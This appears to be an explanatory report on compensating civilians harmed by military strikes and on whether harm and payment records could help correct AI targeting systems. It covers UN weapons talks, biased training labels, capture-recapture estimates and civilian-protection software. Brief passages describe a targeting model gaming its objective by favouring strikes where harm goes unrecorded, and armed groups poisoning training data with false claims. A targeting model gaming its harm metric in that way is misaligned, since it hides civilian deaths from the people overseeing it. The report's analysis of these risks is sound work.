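Some people would make false claims. The Kuwait commission checked samples and compared claims with records, and its small fixed payments limited what a liar could gain. Small payments are also a reason not to make the checks too strict. Paying a false claim costs the fund $5,000 or $10,000, but rejecting a true one leaves a bereaved family with nothing, and a scheme that rejected every false claim would probably reject many true ones too.

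Armed groups may also take the money. Articles of War reports that militias have stolen cows that victims received as reparations through the International Criminal Court. A fund could pay a hospital directly, pay relatives abroad, or hold the money until a family can collect it safely. The Kuwait commission let UN agencies file claims for Palestinians and others who had no government to file for them. These measures don't help much while an armed group controls a town, but that control is a reason to delay a payment rather than cancel it.

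A scheme that covers only autonomous weapons runs a serious risk of discouraging the use of more accurate weapons. Suppose 100 strikes by autonomous drones would kill one civilian and the same strikes by artillery would kill five. At $23,000 a death, the state would pay $23,000 for using the drones and nothing for using the artillery. If the scheme covered every weapon, the state would pay $115,000 for using the artillery. These amounts are probably too small to decide which weapon a commander uses, but a scheme meant to protect civilians should at least not charge less for the deadlier one.

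It is also hard to justify paying a widow if a machine chose to target her husband but not if an officer did. Crootof replied in 2016 that autonomous weapons are different because they choose whom to kill, and that a limited scheme could serve as a test for a wider one. But families would have trouble proving which kind of weapon had harmed them, as with the drones in Ukraine. A state could also save money by having someone press a button to approve each target, since this nominal human control would let it escape liability. A scheme covering all civilian harm from military force would avoid these problems.

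A fund limited to autonomous weapons would be better than none if governments would accept no other. It would have to presume that a weapon was autonomous unless the state produced records showing that a person had controlled it.

### What the UN talks say about redress

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. In 2019 they agreed on the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because machines cannot be accountable. The working draft of a possible new protocol includes a clause on investigating and redressing violations of the law of war, but it does not make states pay for harm from lawful attacks.

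That clause will not bind anyone soon. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the proposal. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists accused both the United States and Russia of obstructing stronger language.

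The dispute was about whether to negotiate binding limits on the weapons, and compensation played little part in it. States that want to pay victims don't need to wait for the talks. A group of allies could agree on common rates and a joint fund before their next operation, and any government can pass a law to compensate the people its own forces harm.

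## Could claims and payment records make targeting systems safer?

A compensation scheme would create a file on each case, showing who died, where and when, what the military found and what the family received. Engineers could in principle use those files to correct the software that contributed to the deaths. No public evidence shows that anyone has trained or tested a targeting system on payment records. The United States has very little to train on, because it has reported only three condolence payments since the start of 2020.

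AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people intend. For a targeting system, it here means acting as the operators intend and the law requires, including restraint toward civilians. The two can conflict. If a commander accepts 100 civilian deaths to kill one suspected fighter, software that proposes such strikes is doing what its operator wants, even if the strikes are unlawful. Harm records are most useful where the operators did not want the result, as with the farmer whose lorry looked like a rocket launcher.

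The records could help in three ways. Engineers could use each confirmed mistake as a labelled example for testing or retraining a model. Planners could set a penalty for expected civilian deaths in software that compares possible strikes. And a government could charge the payments to the organisation that caused the harm, which would give it a reason to fix the fault.

### From strike log to corrected model

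Suppose the military did everything right after the farmer's death. When the officer approved the strike, the system saved the model's version, the video frame, the model's confidence that the frame showed a launcher (say 87 percent), the officer's decision and how long it took. The farmer's cousin reported the death. Assessors matched his report to the log and found that the farmer was a civilian, and a commander paid the widow.

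An analyst then runs the saved frame through the saved model, gets the same wrong answer, and finds that the training images included hardly any lorries carrying pipe. The supplier adds some, and testers check that the new version recognises the farmer's lorry and still spots real launchers. The command withdraws the old version everywhere, because every drone running it could make the same mistake.

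Almost every step in this chain can currently fail. Central Command could not tell whether software had helped to select the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Even a saved confidence score would be hard to interpret. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how certain a command must be before it treats a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that its instructions covered only terminology. One command might therefore accept a score of 87 percent that another would consider too low.

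A log should also name whoever is responsible for the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. Its definition covers autonomous weapons, though the paper lists defence use among the limits of its design.

The cousin's report may reach an office with hardly any staff. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Central Command's civilian harm team from ten to one. When Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of casualties from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, it learned that the command had no way to receive such evidence.

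Assessors are supposed to identify and document the cause of the harm. But in its report for 2025, the Department of War gives no cause for any of the three Yemen strikes. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not given assessors a standard list of questions, so two commands could record different facts about similar mistakes. Payment records add little information about the cause, because a commander can pay without knowing why the strike went wrong.

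The Pentagon also lacks a common place to store what it learns. It planned a data platform that would hold every command's harm reports and lessons in one format from October 2025, but the Army stopped funding the work after completing three of five trial releases. User tests had also found the platform unusable. The Center of Excellence needed it for three of the nine purposes Congress gave the office. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the watchdog that the department was complying with the law and would finish reviewing its civilian harm policy by the end of 2026.

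### What a trainer would see

Missing records matter more because the surviving ones are not typical. In an invented example, a military carries out 1,000 strikes with the help of a targeting model, misidentifies the target in 50, acknowledges 10 of those mistakes and pays one family.

| What the trainer counts | Errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All misidentifications | 50 | 5% |
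| Acknowledged misidentifications | 10 | 1% |
| Payments | 1 | 0.1% |

A trainer who relied on payments would think the model made one-fiftieth as many mistakes as it did. If the trainer also labelled every unpaid strike as correct, the 49 unpaid mistakes would enter the training data as successes, and the model would learn to repeat them.

Payments could also mislead the trainer about which version of a model is better. Suppose the old version makes 50 mistakes in a region that reporters cannot reach, and one family receives money. The new version makes 25 mistakes in 1,000 strikes near a large US base, and five families receive money. The new version looks five times worse if judged by payments, although it makes half as many mistakes.

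Records can differ widely from what happened. The Intercept reported that in May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Many of those reports may be wrong, and one strike can use several munitions, but a single investigation is not enough to calculate an error rate.

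Official records can also mislabel the kind of mistake. The Pentagon's reviewers found misidentification in 4 percent of the cases they accepted in Iraq and Syria, while a study cited by Lawfare attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The wars differed, but the gap may also reflect the far larger number of U.S. troops in Afghanistan who could discover that a dead "insurgent" was a farmer.

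Some payments follow strikes in which the software made no error. If the military paid Barakat for the Barisha strike and a trainer marked Maven's apparently correct detection of the van as a mistake, the model would learn to overlook vans. Treating payments for incidental harm as evidence of software errors would cause the same problem.

Labels that give the cause of harm would be more useful than labels that show whether compensation was paid. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, from CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, finds that every one of more than 2,000 incidents followed at least one of 12 pathways to harm. Engineers can use a label such as "the crew lost track of the vehicle" to work out what to change, which they can't do with a label such as "paid".

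Training on only a few labels is risky even when they are accurate. Devitt (2022) describes a model that learned to predict severe Covid from lung scans. Many of the sickest patients had been lying down for their scans, so the model treated lying down as a sign of serious illness. If most of the confirmed mistakes came from one dusty valley, a targeting model might learn that dust means civilians. False claims are another risk. Just Security warns that bad actors might poison training data, and an armed group could do so by falsely claiming that its launchers were farm lorries.

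Confirmed mistakes are therefore safer to use as test cases. Before a new version goes into service, testers can run it on the saved images from every known error and reject it if it repeats too many of them. They should withhold some of these cases from the supplier, because its engineers may otherwise fix only the specific errors they have seen.

To learn the overall error rate, a military could investigate strikes at random instead of waiting for complaints. Thorough checks on 100 of the 1,000 strikes would find about five misidentifications. From that sample, the military could estimate that the true rate was probably between 2 and 11 percent. That range is wide but much closer to the truth than the 0.1 percent estimated from payments. The method would work only where investigators could reach witnesses, at least by phone, and had reliable coordinates.

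### Estimating the mistakes nobody acknowledged

Outsiders can estimate the number of harmful incidents by comparing lists, even when they cannot choose strikes at random from a secret log. Suppose the military acknowledges 40 harmful incidents in a campaign, monitoring groups record 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The military acknowledged one in five of the monitors' incidents. If it acknowledged the same share of all incidents, its 40 are a fifth of the total, so there were about 200.

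The formula is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. Here N is 40 × 100 / 20 = 200. The two lists together contain 120 different incidents, so about 80 would be missing from both. Chance variation in the overlap alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of roughly 50 either way.

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In 2003, Peru's truth commission used a version with several lists of victims to estimate that about 69,000 people died in the country's internal conflict, although it had documented only about 24,000 deaths. The economist Silvio Rendón later reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000, so the result can depend heavily on the choice of statistical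 model.

The simple formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Military and monitors' lists usually aren't independent, because the military learns about many incidents from the monitors, as it did with all 15 of its open cases in Yemen. Large strikes also tend to appear on both lists, while a strike that kills one shepherd may appear on neither.

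Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the true total is 400 incidents. Two independent lists of 40 and 100 would share about ten. If the military copies enough cases from the monitors to raise the overlap to 20, the formula gives 200, half the true total.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the military learns mainly of incidents near its bases and the monitors mainly of incidents in cities with good internet, because the lists will overlap too little. Spelling mistakes also hide matches. If 25 incidents are on both lists but five fail to match because someone wrote "Siha" instead of "Sihah", the estimate rises from 160 to 200. False reports on either list also raise it.

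The method fails when the official list is very short. The Pentagon accepts three harmful strikes in Yemen in 2025. If a monitoring group recorded all three, the formula returns the group's own total. A third source, such as hospital or burial records, would help analysts measure how far the lists depend on each other. Even then, the result would be an estimate for a whole campaign. It could show that a military is missing most of its errors, but it could not identify individual errors, such as a lorry that the model misclassified.

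### Putting a price on a death

Software that compares possible strikes could count expected civilian deaths against each one. Payment records might seem to provide a dollar value for each death. If a strike carries a 10 percent risk of killing one civilian and the military pays $5,000 for a death, the expected cost is 0.1 × $5,000, or $500.

US safety regulators use a far higher figure. In 2024, the Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the same 10 percent risk costs $1.37 million.

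The table applies these and two other figures from past payments. The last column shows how many expected deaths it would take for the payments to equal the price of one Hellfire missile, roughly $150,000.

| Value placed on a death | Cost of a 10% risk of one death | Expected deaths that cost as much as the missile |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (basic US condolence payment) | $500 | 30 |
| $150,000 (Flight 655 victim without a wage) | $15,000 | 1 |
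| $2 million (average 11 September award) | $200,000 | 0.075 |
| $13.7 million (US transport regulator) | $1.37 million | 0.011 |

A targeting system that valued civilian lives at the condolence rate would accept up to 30 civilian deaths to hit a target worth one missile. The Pentagon never meant the payments to be used this way, since it offers them as sympathy, not compensation.

Payments also vary with local prices and customs, so a system that used them to weigh civilian deaths would give poorer people's lives less weight. Suppose a military pays $2,000 for a death in a village and $10,000 for one in a richer town. If software chose between two ways to hit the same target by the lowest expected payment, it would choose four expected deaths in the village, at $8,000, over one in the town. Records from Afghanistan would also add a bias against women, since payments for them were sometimes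 less than half of those for men. The Department of Transportation, by contrast, uses the same value of life for everyone, regardless of income.

Using the regulator's figure everywhere would remove the bias, but it would still treat civilian deaths as something a commander can buy. Under the rules on attacks, no military advantage makes a deliberate attack on civilians lawful, and money is not a factor in the proportionality test.

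A fixed limit fits those rules better. A military could forbid a strike if the chance that the target is civilian exceeds 2 percent, or if nobody has checked the site in the past 30 days. Under the second limit, planners could not have bombed the Minab school using a record that was years old, however valuable they thought the target was. Software could then compare only the permitted strikes and favour the one with the least expected harm.

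Strict limits have drawbacks too. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air campaign in Afghanistan, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that tight rules stopped US forces from killing the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. A limit also works only if the probabilities behind it are accurate. If a model's estimated chance of error is 1 percent but it is wrong 5 percent of the time, all of its mistakes may pass a 2 percent limit. Random audits could reveal the difference.

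Limits can apply to a whole system as well as to a single strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, and notes that no rule now requires them. Aviation shows what can happen without such a rule. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, analysts at the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

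### Would a bill make the military fix the fault?

Payments could still influence the institution, even if they have no place in the software. In theory, an organisation that has to pay for its mistakes will spend money to prevent them. But present payments are far too small to have that effect. The $3 million that Congress authorises each year is about 0.0003 percent of a Pentagon budget of around $1 trillion. Adding better images to a model's training data would probably cost more than paying the families.

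The source of the money also matters, because if a central fund pays, the unit that fired and the office that bought the software pay nothing. American cities often pay damages for their police in a similar way, from general funds. The law professor Joanna Schwartz, in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), studied five forces that examined the claims against them anyway. The claims included alleged misconduct missing from the officers' own reports, and some forces used them to find problem units and poor training. Their experience suggests that the information in claims can be more useful to an institution than the threat of having to pay them.

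Militaries have other reasons to want fewer mistakes. Joint Staff and command officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that misidentification wastes munitions and staff time. A missile that hits a farmer also leaves the real launcher in place. The military suffers these losses whether or not anyone pays the farmer's widow, but a commander who believes the farmer was an insurgent will not notice them.

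### Rewarding the people who report harm

If recorded harm counts against a unit, its officers have an incentive to record less of it. They can do so without lying, by closing a report because the coordinates do not match, accepting a claim that the dead were fighters, or not calling witnesses. Software can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A model trained to keep recorded harm low would learn to rate strikes as safest in places without phones or reporters, because harm there is less likely to be recorded.

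Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share such warnings. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before publishing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

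A military could copy much of this. Analysts and drone crews could report near misses, such as a strike they cancelled because children appeared, to an office outside their chain of command. A near miss shows the same fault as a fatal mistake, and officers have less reason to hide it. Protection from punishment should not extend to war crimes, though, and the office should not keep the basic facts of a strike from the victims' families. Similarly, in US lawsuits over plane crashes, litigants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators gather. Drone crews also lack one motive that pilots have to report problems, since a pilot may die in the next crash.

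Driverless car safety relies more on compulsory reporting. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle, and the software misjudged where it would go. Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet and filed a recall. The farmer's case needs this kind of correction, which was possible because the company kept the data, knew which version had failed and could replace it in every car.

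Cruise, another driverless-car company, tried to conceal part of an accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The company left the dragging out of its reports to the federal regulator. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, and California suspended its permits to operate without a driver. A military scheme would likewise need to punish concealment more heavily than error. Regulators could obtain video of the crash because it happened on a city street, but the only video of a strike usually belongs to the force that fired.

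Public databases of AI incidents avoid that dependence by drawing on the press, with mixed results. The entry on Barisha in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* relies on reporting published seven years after the strike. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation that calls the school bombing a clear case of harm caused by the use of an AI system, but later reporting pointed mainly to an outdated database record. The databases also don't count the strikes that used AI without harming anyone, so they cannot give an error rate, but they can show engineers what kinds of failure to test for.

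### Tools that look for civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on several thousand past incidents of civilian harm to suggest four protective software functions. One would warn a crew when people enter the area around a target. Another would compare the latest images with those that planners used to estimate civilian harm, and flag changes such as extra cars beside a building. A third would detect that a drone had started following the wrong vehicle. The last would recognise protected symbols such as the red cross, a function the Australian military has already tested in the field. Just Security adds that software would also have to deal with the many aid group logos that the Geneva Conventions do not list.

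These functions address mistakes recorded in the military's own files. Crews often failed to notice civilians near a target, and a precise missile does not help if the crew has chosen the wrong person. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they saw no military seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

The remaining staff at the Center of Excellence have used Maven to give commanders a fuller picture of civilian life, and they have built an AI assistant that analyses civilian surroundings. According to The Intercept, the assistant cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent in an army exercise. That figure measures how quickly the assessments were produced, not whether they were correct.

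Palantir now promotes its own tools for protecting civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this emphasis with the politics of a divided Washington. The company's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the search always includes the military's no-strike list, but the customer chooses the other data, the size of the circle and how often to run the check. Another product, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for signs of civilians in news reports, videos and social media posts. A targeting officer then accepts or rejects what it finds.

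Searching such sources could make a real difference, and might have turned up the Minab school's website. But commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before that strike, and another one would have helped only if they had taken the time to read it. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told the magazine that she saw a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to check who lives around a target. Deptula doubts that the tools would be much use in a war with China, where planners might face thousands of targets a day. People would also have the least time to do their own checks in a war like that.

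*As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that the company audit how customers use its products and correct any problems. Such an audit could use harm records. Palantir or the Pentagon could run the Collateral Concern Check on past strikes that killed civilians, using only the data available at the time, and count how many it would have flagged. They would also have to run it on strikes that went as planned to see how often it flags those too, since officers soon learn to ignore a tool that warns them about everything. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a test.
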